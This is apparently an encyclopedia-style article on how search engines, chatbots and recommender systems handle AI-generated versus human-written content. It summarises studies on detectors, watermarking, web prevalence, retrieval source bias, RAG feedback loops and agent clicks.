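# Keeping AI-generated and human-generated records apart in systems that rank or learn from them

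## What does keeping AI and human records apart mean?

Keeping AI and human records apart means treating an item differently depending on whether a person or a model made it. For example, a search engine might hide AI-written pages, or a music service might label AI-made songs. Search engines, recommender systems, review sites and chatbot leaderboards rank material from outside sources, and AI developers train models on much of the same material. AI makes a growing share of it.

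A single AI-written page can pass through many systems, as articles in Grokipedia do. Elon Musk's company xAI launched this online encyclopedia in October 2025, and a model writes all of it. Search engines index its articles alongside Wikipedia's, although *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, an analysis by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, found that they rank much lower on average. Chatbots cite them too. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* excerpts a Verge report in which Glen Allsopp of Ahrefs said the firm had tested 13.6 million prompts and found references to Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses, or about 2%. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* summarises tests by the Guardian in which GPT-5.2 relied on the encyclopedia for claims about the Iranian government's ties to a telecommunications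 company. If a web crawler also collects an article, it can end up in the training text of later models, which may then write new versions of the encyclopedia.

### Records and their provenance

A record is any item that a system ranks or learns from, such as a page, song, review, vote, click or test answer. Its provenance is information about who or what made it, and how. Grokipedia's provenance is public knowledge, but for most web pages, only the site's owner knows whether a model wrote the text, and the owner doesn't have to tell search engines.

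Even complete provenance would not let us label every record as either human or AI, because many have mixed authorship, meaning that a person and an AI both shaped them. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that writers may use a model to outline, draft, rewrite or edit. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and a vice president at Amazon Web Services, described the relation as "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy" in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*. Some Grokipedia articles also seem to have mixed authorship. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin compared nearly 18,000 of the most-edited English Wikipedia pages with Grokipedia's articles on the same topics and found that many pairs closely resembled each other. A model produced the Grokipedia text in those pairs, but Wikipedia's volunteers had probably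 done much of the work behind it.

Where provenance is missing, an operator can fall back on a detector, a program that estimates from the record alone whether AI made it. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-made records that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-made records that it wrongly flags. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a 2026 study by the digital marketing agency Graphite, measured both for three commercial detectors. Graphite had three current models write 2,000 articles each, and the detectors caught between 98% and 99.9% of them on average. The detectors also flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of 15,700 articles from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which people almost certainly wrote. These results are good, but the test was easy. Graphite did not try the detectors on AI drafts that a person had then reworked, the kind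 of record whose origin is hardest to determine.

The third number, prevalence, is the share of a collection's records that are AI-made. It determines how far anyone can trust a single flag. The same detector's flags will be mostly false alarms in a collection with hardly any AI text and mostly correct in one that is half AI.

A detector's flag is also no substitute for a record of where a text came from. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents the case as a warning against treating an uncertain measurement as a verdict on authorship.

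### Four remedies and four places to apply them

An operator who has some idea of which records are AI-made can treat them in four ways. The operator can exclude them, label them as AI-made but leave them in place, rank them separately so that they compete only with each other, or reweight them so that they count for less while staying in the same list or dataset as other records. For example, a search engine could drop Grokipedia from its index, put a notice beside each of its articles, move the articles to an "AI" tab, or lower their scores.

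Each remedy can be applied when a system first takes in a record, when it ranks records for users, when someone uses records to evaluate a product or model, or when a developer trains a model on them.

| Remedy | On entry | In ranking | In evaluation | In training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclude | Refuse the upload or skip the page | Leave it out of the results | Discard the vote or answer | Drop the document from the dataset |
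| Label | Ask the uploader to declare AI use | Show a notice beside the result | Report scores with the AI share stated | Tag the document's origin in the text |
| Rank separately | File it in a second catalogue | Give it its own chart or tab | Publish a second leaderboard | Does not apply |
| Reweight | Admit only a fraction | Lower its score | Count the vote for less | Sample the document less often |

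Exclusion is the extreme case of reweighting. If a human-made record has a weight of 1, an excluded record has a weight of 0, and reweighting covers the values in between. When a record's origin is uncertain, its weight can depend on a detector's estimate, so a page with a 60% chance of being AI-written loses only part of its influence. With exclusion, the page is either removed or kept at full weight.

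Where an operator separates the records matters as much as how. A decision made at collection affects every later use, since nobody can rank, cite or train on a page that the crawler skipped. An operator who separates records only in training can still show the page to searchers. This can make sense because an accurate AI-written answer may be useful to a reader and still be poor material for a new model. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley who is also an AI company's technology chief, told Axios that models' abilities come from information that people put on the web without AI, and asked what future models would learn from if people stopped producing it. His concern is about training data and doesn't give a search engine a reason to hide an accurate page.

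### The translation watermark of 2011

Researchers at Google encountered the training version of this problem more than a decade before ChatGPT. At the time, developers trained translation systems on pairs of documents in two languages, which they mined from the web. Meanwhile, output from free services such as Google Translate was appearing on the web. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) warned that new systems would learn and reinforce their predecessors' mistakes.

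To estimate the size of the problem, they mined document pairs and searched each page's source code for plug-ins that translate and publish text automatically. The three worst languages were Tagalog, Hindi and Galician, where such pages supplied 50.6%, 44.5% and 41.9% of the text paired with English. The method was bound to undercount because it could not detect machine translations pasted in by hand.

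Their proposal was a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that lets a record be recognised later as AI-made. It exploited the fact that a sentence usually has several acceptable translations:

1. The system generates a set of candidate translations for each sentence, 100 of them in the experiments.
2. A secret function converts each candidate into a string of ones and zeros that looks random.
3. The system publishes a candidate whose string has unusually many ones, provided that it is nearly as good a translation as the best candidate.
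4. To test a document found on the web, the developer applies the same function and counts the ones.

Ordinary text should give ones about half the time. If a document yields n digits and x of them are ones, the probability of getting at least x ones by chance is P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, i) · 0.5ⁿ, summed from i = x to n. The researchers treated a document as their own output when that probability fell below 5%. In a document that yields 1,000 digits, 527 ones are enough.

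Changing one word in a sentence scrambles the whole string, so small edits threatened the scheme. The researchers therefore also tried applying the function to every run of three to five words, so that an edit damages only the runs that contain it. At a loss in translation quality that they considered acceptable (0.2 points on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a human translation), this version detected 77% of watermarked French text, down from 85% with the whole-sentence version. Its false positive rates were between 3.5% and 7.5% across French, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish.

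In the terms above, this is exclusion in training, with provenance that the maker supplies. It works only on the maker's own output, so Google could have filtered out its own translations this way but not Microsoft's. Venugopal and colleagues showed that the contamination existed and that a developer could find its own share of it. They assumed that removing it would help, but never tested this by training a translation system with and without the flagged documents.

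### How much of the web is AI-made

The problem affected a few language pairs in 2011 and now extends across the web. In the most thorough count, Visokay and colleagues sampled 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 domains. They drew the pages from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly scans the public web and publishes an open archive of it. After correcting for detector error, they estimate that 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%).

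The rise in prevalence has sped up, from 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023 to 4.6 points a year between then and January 2025, and 8.1 points a year since.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it assumes that the detectors' accuracy changed once after 2021 and then stayed constant. Reasonable variations on the statistical model moved the estimate only between 22.3% and 24.2%. But in a small pilot where the false positive rate could keep drifting, estimates ranged from 9% to 22%, because the model could then treat a rise in flags as a detector getting worse. The finding that prevalence has risen steeply is much more reliable than the estimate of its exact level.

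AI text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that depends on how many other domains link to a domain and how important those are. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central tier, which includes sites such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and on 27.5% of pages in the least central tier. The least central tier covers nine-tenths of all domains, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The gap hardly changes after adjusting for language, page length and type of domain. The two least central tiers together account for 79% of the total increase since December 2021.

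The share of pages with AI text also varied by language and type of site. AI text appeared on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English, though the second figure is less reliable because detectors perform worse outside English. It appeared on 29.5% of .com pages and about 6% of .edu and .gov pages.

Other published figures range from 10% to 50%, mostly because they cover different sets of pages and define AI use differently. The 23.6% covers pages of any age that the crawler could reach and that had at least 500 characters of text, and it includes pages that a model only edited. Graphite looked only at new English-language articles and counted one as AI-generated only if AI had produced or assisted with most of it. It found a share of 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research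 Center essay, reported from a single sample that 10% of all English pages in July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship, compared with 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a date, according to the essay's published methodology, so the 35% applies to a small part of the web.

Pew's 10% is still well below the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues give for English-only pages. Pew reported the raw share of flagged pages, without correcting for AI text that a detector misses, and did not restrict its sample to pages with a substantial main text. Visokay and colleagues calculate that the same detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English pages if they dropped that restriction too, which is closer to Pew's figure but still higher.

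A second puzzle is that the AI share across all pages has been climbing faster than ever, although Graphite found that the share among new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. A steady share among new pages still raises the overall share, since new pages keep replacing older, human-written ones. If new pages arrive at a rate r and have an AI share f, and the whole collection has an AI share s, then s grows by about r(f − s) a year. But that growth should slow as s approaches f. The most likely explanation is that much of the recent increase comes from pages that Graphite leaves out, such as shop and service pages, or from old pages whose owners have had a model rewrite them. Neither study separates these two sources.

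None of these figures covers everything a ranking system handles. Common Crawl does not reach apps or pages behind a login, and the 500-character minimum rules out most individual reviews, comments and posts. Some paywalled publishers block its crawler, as Axios reported, so human writing is probably more common online than in the archive.

How much AI text a system takes in also depends on how it selects pages. Over the whole period, the most central tier held 4.2% of pages but 30.2% of PageRank, which approximates the share of time that someone following links at random would spend there. That person would come across less AI text than the 24% average. A developer who trained on pages in the proportions that Common Crawl collects them would get that average, before any filtering. A search engine falls somewhere between, depending on how much weight it gives to links and to the text itself.

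## Does AI-written text distort search?

Nearly a quarter of web pages contain AI text, but searchers see only the few pages that an engine ranks highest. AI text distorts search if search engines rank it higher for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. In laboratory tests, many ranking models do this. The effect is usually small and seems to come from how developers train the models, so they can reduce it without removing any pages. In Google's results, however, AI-written articles rank below human-written ones. Chatbots that search the web carry a separate risk, that they may end up reading pages based on their own earlier answers.

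### How search systems score a page

A keyword method scores a page by counting the query's words in it. The best-known one, BM25, uses this formula:

score = Σ idf(w) · (k + 1) · f / (f + k · (1 − b + b · L))

The sum runs over the words w in the query. Here f is the number of times the word appears on the page, L is the page's length divided by the average length, and k and b are constants that the operator chooses. The factor idf(w) is higher for words that appear on fewer pages, so "Galician" counts for more than "language". Each repetition of a word adds less to the score. With k = 1.2 and a page of average length, one occurrence multiplies idf(w) by 1, three multiply it by 1.57 and ten by 1.96.

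A neural retriever can match a query to a page that uses different words. A neural network converts the query and each page into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The page's score is the dot product of its vector and the query's, calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. Because the network learns its conversion from examples, a query about cars can match a page that only says "automobile", while BM25 would give that page a score of zero.

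Many developers train the network with relevance labels, which mark passages that a person judged to answer a query. Training adjusts the vectors so that the labelled passage scores higher than other passages. The examples usually come from MS MARCO, Microsoft's large set of search queries and labelled passages. The network can use any feature that distinguishes the labelled passages, including their style as well as their meaning, which could give AI text an advantage.

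### Measuring source bias

Source bias is a ranking system's preference for AI-written text over human-written text with the same meaning. To test for it, researchers use a model to rewrite every passage in a collection without changing its meaning, then run searches over both versions together. A neutral ranker would favour neither version on average.

One measure subtracts the AI share of the top five results from the human share. Higher positions count for more: the result at rank i has a weight of 1/log₂(1 + i). Suppose a search returns these results:

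| Rank | Weight | Written by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | AI |
| 2 | 0.63 | AI |
| 3 | 0.50 | Human |
| 4 | 0.43 | Human |
| 5 | 0.39 | Human |

The weights add up to 2.95. AI text accounts for 55.3% of that total and human text for 44.7%, so the score is −0.106. The score is negative because the AI results are at the top, even though people wrote three of the five. Scores run from −1, when all five results are AI-written, to +1, when all five are human-written.

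Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, proposed this measure because the one used in earlier studies mixed up origin and relevance. The older measure gave each source credit only for results labelled as relevant. In the paper's example, people wrote six of the top ten results, including the first two, but the older measure still indicates an advantage for AI because the first two were unlabelled and earned no credit.

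Keyword methods don't consistently favour human or AI text. Huang and colleagues had Llama 3 rewrite eight collections and found that BM25, a keyword method, favoured the human versions of all eight when people wrote the queries. When GPT-4 rephrased the queries, the preference moved towards AI text in every collection and ended up near zero in seven. BM25 rewards shared vocabulary, and Llama 3 tended to replace everyday words such as "important" with more formal ones such as "significant", so human queries shared more words with human text. The source of the query matters because chatbots now write search queries too.

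### The perplexity explanation

In 2024, Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers broadly preferred AI text. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reran the test with three of the same retrievers on two collections, SciFact (scientific abstracts) and NQ320K (questions paired with Wikipedia passages). They expressed the gap between the human and AI scores as a percentage of the average of the two. For the top result alone, the gap favoured AI text in all six pairings of retriever and collection, by 7% to 47%. Over the top five results, it was only 2% to 14%. The human and AI versions of a relevant passage usually both appear near the top, and the bias mostly affects which comes first.

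Dai and colleagues linked the preference to low perplexity. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(word | preceding words))

Here n is the number of words, and p is the model's predicted probability for each word. If every word had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words each time. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly generate words to which they assign a high probability.

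Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, tested whether low perplexity causes the higher scores. They had Llama 2 rewrite the same passages at several settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, and the retriever ANCE gave that text higher scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 in each of three collections. They then estimated the effect for six retrievers on three collections. Sixteen of the 18 estimates showed lower perplexity raising scores, and ten of those were statistically significant.

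These estimates are weaker evidence than they seem. The method compares human passages with AI rewrites and attributes the whole difference in scores to perplexity, even though some of it may come from changes in length or formality. The temperature experiment avoids that problem, but it relies on a correlation between averages, which can be strong even when perplexity poorly predicts the score of any single passage.

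Xion and Nejdl therefore compared the relevant human passage for each query with its AI rewrite. They checked how often the retriever gave the higher score to the version with lower perplexity, meaning the one that was more predictable under the retriever's own network. The rates were close to or below the 50% expected by chance, and the rate for Contriever on SciFact was 42%. The perplexity figures may be unreliable, because they attached a standard word-prediction layer to a network that later training had changed. Still, if low perplexity were the main cause of source bias, the retrievers should have favored the lower-perplexity version more often than this.

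### Relevance training as the likely cause

A retriever can also learn without relevance labels, for example by matching excerpts from the same document. Xion and Nejdl tested four unsupervised retrievers and found no consistent preference for human or AI text. For the top result, Contriever favoured human text by 20% on SciFact and 18% on NQ320K, while E5 favoured AI text by 117% on SciFact and human text by 51% on NQ320K. After training on MS MARCO, both retrievers favoured AI text on both collections.

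Xion and Nejdl describe this as a consistent shift towards AI text, but their figures for the top result are less uniform. Training moved the preference towards AI text in five of eight comparisons. In the other three, the preference for AI text was extremely strong before training and weaker afterwards. After training, AI text was preferred in seven of the eight.

The bias also depends on the training text. After training instead on the human-written NQ320K passages, all four retrievers favoured human text on that collection, Contriever by 96%. Contriever favoured AI text by 50% when it was trained on AI rewrites of the same passages. A developer who trains a retriever on today's web without checking for AI text could therefore accidentally strengthen the bias towards AI text.

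The broadest evidence comes from Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections, using the top-five measure above. They then trained the three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO and retested them.

| Retrievers | Tests favouring AI text | Range of scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five trained mainly on relevance labels | 70 of 70 | −0.340 to −0.010 |
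| Five general-purpose models with mixed training | 29 of 70 | −0.236 to +0.642 |
| Three unsupervised models | 16 of 42 | −0.348 to +0.428 |
| The same three after training on MS MARCO | 38 of 42 | −0.282 to +0.121 |

The last two rows are the most informative, because only the training differs between them. Relevance training seems to move retrievers towards a mild preference for AI text, whatever their initial preference. Contriever's score fell from +0.280 to +0.012 on the MS MARCO collection and rose from −0.273 to −0.004 on the HotpotQA collection. This pattern also fits the exceptions in Xion and Nejdl's results.

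The bias is modest in most tests. Averaged over five of the collections, the relevance-trained retrievers scored between −0.09 and −0.15, which means AI text held about 55% to 58% of the weighted top-five positions instead of half. AI rewrites are often shorter than the originals, but passage length does not explain the bias, which remained when Huang and colleagues made the rewrites longer.

Their explanation is that the labelled passages in MS MARCO happen to resemble AI text. Labelled passages are more predictable than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer words, and AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A network that learns to score passages higher for this style will then score AI text higher too. Perplexity alone captures little of the style, since its correlation with the retrievers' scores was only between −0.02 and −0.03 across 57.6 million query-passage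 pairs. The vectors give clearer evidence, because the average difference between AI and human versions points partly in the same direction as the average difference between labelled and unlabelled passages.

### Repairing the ranker

If training causes the bias, changing the training should reduce it. Huang and colleagues trained a retriever in three ways that differed only in the passages it learned to reject. When these passages came from the general collection, the average score was −0.109. When they were passages that people had labelled as relevant to other queries, they were similar in style to the passages the retriever learned to accept, and the average was only −0.023. However, the second retriever was also worse at finding relevant passages.

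Another repair works on a finished retriever:

1. Collect pairs of human passages and AI rewrites. Huang and colleagues used 1,100 pairs, none of them from the collection they were testing.
2. Average the differences between the two vectors in each pair. The result is a direction that separates AI text from human text.
3. Remove the part of every page's vector that lies along this direction, and rank the pages as usual.

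This left 10% of the average bias in ANCE and between 48% and 67% in the other four retrievers. It also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 tests with rewrites by a different model, which suggests that the direction is not specific to one model's style. Wang and colleagues proposed a similar correction, which estimates the effect of perplexity and subtracts it from each page's score.

These repairs treat every page alike. The operator needs some known pairs for calibration but never has to decide whether a particular page is AI-made, so it doesn't risk removing a human writer's page by mistake. This makes repairing the ranker a better remedy for source bias than excluding pages. Removing every suspected AI page to correct a bias of a few percentage points would also remove many useful pages.

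A repaired ranker can still return AI-written pages that are wrong, and the repair does not reduce the number of AI-written pages. The tests also compare only human passages with their paraphrases, whereas most AI pages on the web are not paraphrases of a single human page. Commercial search engines use signals, such as links, that the tested retrievers do not. Researchers have reported similar preferences in recommender systems, which use still other signals.

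### When AI pages fill the index

Even an unbiased ranker returns mostly AI pages if they are numerous and match the query well. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), researchers at the South Korean search company Naver, simulated this in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They took 1,000 queries from MS MARCO and collected ten pages for each through Google. They then had a small model, GPT-5-nano, write 20 more pages per query in the style of a content farm, each merging several of the Google pages and using distinctive keywords from them. They added one AI page per query in each of 20 rounds, until two-thirds of the available pages were AI-written. They ranked the pages with BM25 and, separately, with GPT-5-nano, which also answered each query from the top ten.

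| AI share of available pages | AI share of top ten, BM25 | AI share of top ten, GPT-5-nano | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, GPT-5-nano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69% | 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 68% | 70% |

The AI pages took more than their share of the top ten, but this is not source bias, because their content differed from that of the pages they displaced. They combined the best material from several sources, and an automated judge rated 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the Google pages. A ranker that favours correct pages should rank them higher. The experiment mainly shows how easily someone can take over search results by summarising them.

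Yu and colleagues call the outcome a collapse in source diversity, hidden by stable accuracy. They inferred this loss from the AI share and did not measure how much the pages differed. Their concern is still reasonable, because each AI page repeats material from the same ten originals, so ten results that agree are no longer ten independent confirmations. An error in one original could also spread to many of the AI pages.

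In a second experiment, the researchers tried to mislead the system. One model wrote engaging articles without using the Google pages, and another replaced facts in those articles with plausible falsehoods. When the articles were two-thirds of the available pages, they made up 19% of BM25's top ten results but less than 0.1% of GPT-5-nano's. The system's answers almost never cited them. With BM25, the share of correct answers fell from 68% to 66%, and with GPT-5-nano it stayed at 68%.

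GPT-5-nano filtered out the false articles and kept the accurate ones without information about who wrote them. For a search engine meant to return correct results, filtering by content therefore worked better here than filtering by origin would have. It takes more computation, though, because a model must read every candidate page, and Yu and colleagues consider that impractical for many large systems. A more skilful attacker might also get false articles past the model.

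### When a chatbot reads its own answers

Chatbots with web search use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG: the system finds relevant pages, adds their text to the model's prompt and has the model answer from them. If someone turns the answer into an article, the chatbot may later find that article and treat it as evidence. In *RAG Collapse* (2026), Druck and Smith, who both work at Graphite, simulated this loop:

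1. They began with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question.
2. The model answered the question ten times from those pages.
3. The model expanded one of its answers into an article, and the article joined the pool of pages.
4. A search tool picked the ten most relevant excerpts from the pool, and the process repeated for up to 30 rounds.

In two other versions, the new articles replaced the original pages, either one per round or all at once. For questions that compare named things, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", Druck and Smith counted the answers as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same things. For other questions, they required every pair of answers they sampled to be paraphrases of each other.

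Of 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 79.6% ended in collapse. In the largest set, which used the search tool and 742 comparison questions, the collapse rate rose from 7% in the first round to 74% in the last. The answers did not collapse without the new articles. Chance partly determined what survived. In one run about the best video games of all time, all of the first ten answers named *Half-Life*, but none of the last ten did.

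When Druck and Smith replaced a single page, the share of collapsed comparison questions rose from 3% to 23% in one round. Replacing every page raised it only a little further, to 29%.

The cause appears to be self-authorship, not AI authorship in general. A detector classified about 40% of the original pages in these runs as AI-written, yet hardly any comparison questions had collapsed at the start. After one replacement, the model cited the article based on its own answer 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written pages. Some of this gap reflects quality, since the new articles answered the question more directly. After adjusting for eight quality ratings, Druck and Smith found that self-authorship still added 26 percentage points to the citation rate, while being AI-written added nothing.

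Druck and Smith suspect self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs more highly than their quality warrants. Earlier evidence is mixed. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reported that models favoured text they had generated when rating passages on their own, even when that text was false. In a RAG setting, however, the GPT model strongly preferred human-written passages with the correct answer. This is compatible with Druck and Smith's result, because the 2024 study offered a choice between true and false passages, while many of their questions have no single correct answer. A chatbot may therefore mostly avoid repeating its own factual errors and still recommend a narrower range of options.

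The simulations probably overstate the speed of collapse, because they include no new human-written pages and every new article answers exactly the question under test. They also measure whether answers become the same, not whether they become worse. Even so, a loop that can remove a product or a book from a chatbot's recommendations by chance would matter to the product's maker or the book's author.

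Filtering out AI-written pages would not fully break the loop. Suppose a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time, then writes an article about the list without AI help. A detector would correctly classify the wording as human-written, but the selection of films came from the model, and the article would feed that selection back. Druck and Smith raise this problem but do not simulate it, so the size of the effect is unknown. They add that writers who rely on Google's top results have always created a similar loop, although AI makes derivative articles much easier to produce.

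A filter for AI text would therefore miss some of the pages that could cause collapse. It would also remove many pages that showed no sign of causing it, although Druck and Smith did not test what happens when the pool gradually fills with articles by other models. Removing near-duplicates from the search results might be a better-targeted remedy, but they did not test that either.

### What search engines and chatbots show in practice

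Most articles in Google's results still appeared to be human-written in mid-2025. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, Graphite ran 31,493 search terms in June 2025 and checked the English-language articles on the first two pages of results. A detector classified 86% as human-written and 14% as AI-generated. Among articles ranked first, the AI share was only 7%. When a search returned both kinds of article, the human-written ones ranked higher on average. Graphite's earlier study, *AI Content & Search*, used a different detector and found an AI share of 12%.

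The true share in 2025 may have been lower still. The detector had a false positive rate of 4.2% and missed 0.6% of AI articles, so the true share p should satisfy 0.14 = 0.994p + 0.042(1 − p), which gives about 10%. The same correction reduces the share among first-place results to about 3%. This correction assumes the detector is equally good at recognising AI drafts that people have edited, which Graphite did not test.

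These figures are lower than the AI share of new articles, which is about half. The gap doesn't prove that Google demotes AI text, because search results include many pages from before ChatGPT, and older sites have had more time to attract links. Google's policy on AI content may also play a part. Graphite's data cannot separate these causes, but they do show that any source bias in Google's ranking models was not strong enough to put AI articles on top. Graphite suspects that poor rankings are also why the AI share of new articles stopped growing, since publishers had less to gain from AI articles.

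Chatbots cite AI-written pages more often, at least on some topics. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of the 26,266 different sources cited, and a detector classified about 16% of these as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure is probably too low, because its denominator includes sources without readable text. If such sources were as common for ChatGPT as in the whole sample, excluding them would raise its share to about 10%.

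Allaham and Diakopoulos treat 16% as a lower bound. In their test, the detector missed 31% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated articles. If it missed the same share of the AI-written sources among those cited, and flagged no human-written ones, the true share would be about 23%. That is close to the estimate for the web as a whole, and would mean that these engines neither favor nor avoid AI text. But the miss rate is uncertain, because people may have written some of the 105 articles.

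Most of the AI-generated sources came from obscure sites. The 25 most-cited domains, which include Wikipedia and several government sites, supplied only 2.9% of them. An engine could cite far fewer AI-written pages by relying more on established sites, but it would also lose human-written pages from small sites. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the AI-generated sources were less accurate than the rest, so their audit does not show whether this change would improve the answers.

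Other figures for ChatGPT are much higher. Druck and Smith classified 38.9% of the pages it cited for their questions as AI-generated in January 2026, and 42.7% in June. Most of the difference probably comes from the questions. They mainly asked for the best product, place or service, which is what marketers write about. In June, the share was 45.8% for those questions and 27.5% for the others. They also used a different detector and counted pages that mixed human and AI text. None of these audits can identify which pages came from ChatGPT's own answers, so nobody knows how close ChatGPT is to the loop in the simulations.

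## Does AI-generated content distort recommendations?

Most recommender systems train on their users' behaviour, so clicks on what the system shows today shape what it shows tomorrow. A small preference for AI-made records could therefore grow over time, as it does in simulations. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on a real platform, where AI agents that browse and buy for people may also be changing the data. The streaming service Deezer and the image-sharing site Pinterest already treat AI-made records differently, but neither appears to have published a controlled test of the results.

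### How the loop works

A recommender predicts what a user will want next. On a shopping site, the cycle works like this:

1. The system takes a set of candidate products and scores each one against the user's history.
2. It shows the products with the highest scores.
3. The user clicks on some of them, and those products join the user's history.
4. The developer trains the next version of the system on the accumulated clicks.

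Users can only click on products they see, and they click more on those near the top, so the click log reflects the system's earlier rankings as well as users' taste. If one version of the system ranks products with AI-written descriptions slightly too high, those products collect extra clicks, and the next version, trained on those clicks, overestimates how much users like the descriptions.

### Source bias in a simulated loop

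AI text can enter the recommendation cycle through the candidates, the users' histories or the training data. *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) simulated its spread from one to the next. The study used Amazon data on health, beauty and sports products and treated each review as a click. ChatGPT rewrote every product description, so each product had a human version and an AI version. The recommenders used only the descriptions to predict a user's next product from up to ten products in their history.

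| Phase | Where AI text appears | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human text dominates | Candidates | AI versions ranked higher in 21 of 24 tests |
| Human and AI text coexist | Candidates and histories | The preference grew with the AI share of the history |
| AI text dominates | Candidates, histories and training data | The preference grew from round to round, then levelled off |

The 24 tests combined four recommenders, two networks for reading the text and three product categories. In each test, Zhou and colleagues scored how high the correct product ranked with human text and with AI text, and expressed the gap as a percentage of the two scores' average. The results ranged from 5% in favour of human text to 41% in favour of AI text. Rewrites by Google's Gemini Pro gained more than ChatGPT's in all 24 tests. The researchers' colleagues judged 150 examples and showed no clear preference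 for either version, so shoppers' taste doesn't seem to explain the gap.

The researchers had to simulate the clicks for the last phase. In their model, a user looks at the product at rank k with probability 1/k^η, so a higher η means lower ranks get less attention. They then retrained the recommenders on the simulated clicks, with a matching share of AI versions in the histories, and repeated the process. Even recommenders that had slightly favoured human text came to favour AI text. On health products, the gap in favour of AI text reached 109% to 122% without a correction, although the paper does not state after how many rounds. At 122%, the AI version's score is about four times the human version's. The recommenders' accuracy scores also fell between the first and twentieth rounds in all 12 combinations of recommender and category, by 3 to 16 points out of 100.

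The simulation probably exaggerates how fast the preference grows. In the main experiment η was infinite, so the simulated user looked only at the top product, and an AI version ranked just ahead of the human version would get every click. Zhou and colleagues also tried three click models that learn from data, and the preference grew even faster, but these were still simulations. Real shops rarely list the same product twice with different descriptions, and many recommenders rely on purchase patterns as well as text. The loss of accuracy is also hard to interpret. The researchers attribute it to the AI text, but they report no run of the same loop with human text alone, and repeated training on simulated clicks might have reduced accuracy anyway.

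Their correction changes how the recommender learns. A model rewrites every description once, whoever wrote the original, and training then penalises any difference between the scores of the two versions:

loss = ranking loss + α · Σ |score(rewrite) − score(original)| + β · history term

The history term does the same for a user's past products, and also keeps different users' histories from becoming too similar. The constants α and β set the strength of the penalties. When several models had written the AI descriptions, the correction reduced the gap on health products to between 5% and 13%, sometimes in favour of human text. It worked less well when ChatGPT had written all the descriptions and Llama 3 supplied the rewrites used in the correction. Two of the four recommenders then still favoured AI text, by 26% and 29%. Accuracy improved in eight of 12 comparisons and fell by less than two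 points in the others. Like the repairs to search rankers, this method needs no detector and removes no products.

### When agents do the clicking

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks such as browsing and shopping. Its clicks can enter the same log as human clicks, and the next version of the recommender may learn from them as if they showed human taste. According to figures from the cybersecurity firm Human Security, reported in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), 77% of agent traffic in 2025 went to product search pages. The figure doesn't measure what share of a shop's visitors are agents.

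Agent clicks also affect how operators judge their systems. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) points out that the usual metrics for recommenders, such as click-through rate, mainly measure human engagement. A rising click-through rate is weaker evidence of satisfied customers if agents make many of the clicks.

We found no measurements of how agent clicks change a recommender trained on both agent and human clicks. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) suggests that simulation may be the only source of such data at first. The closest real-world evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 where only AI agents can post.

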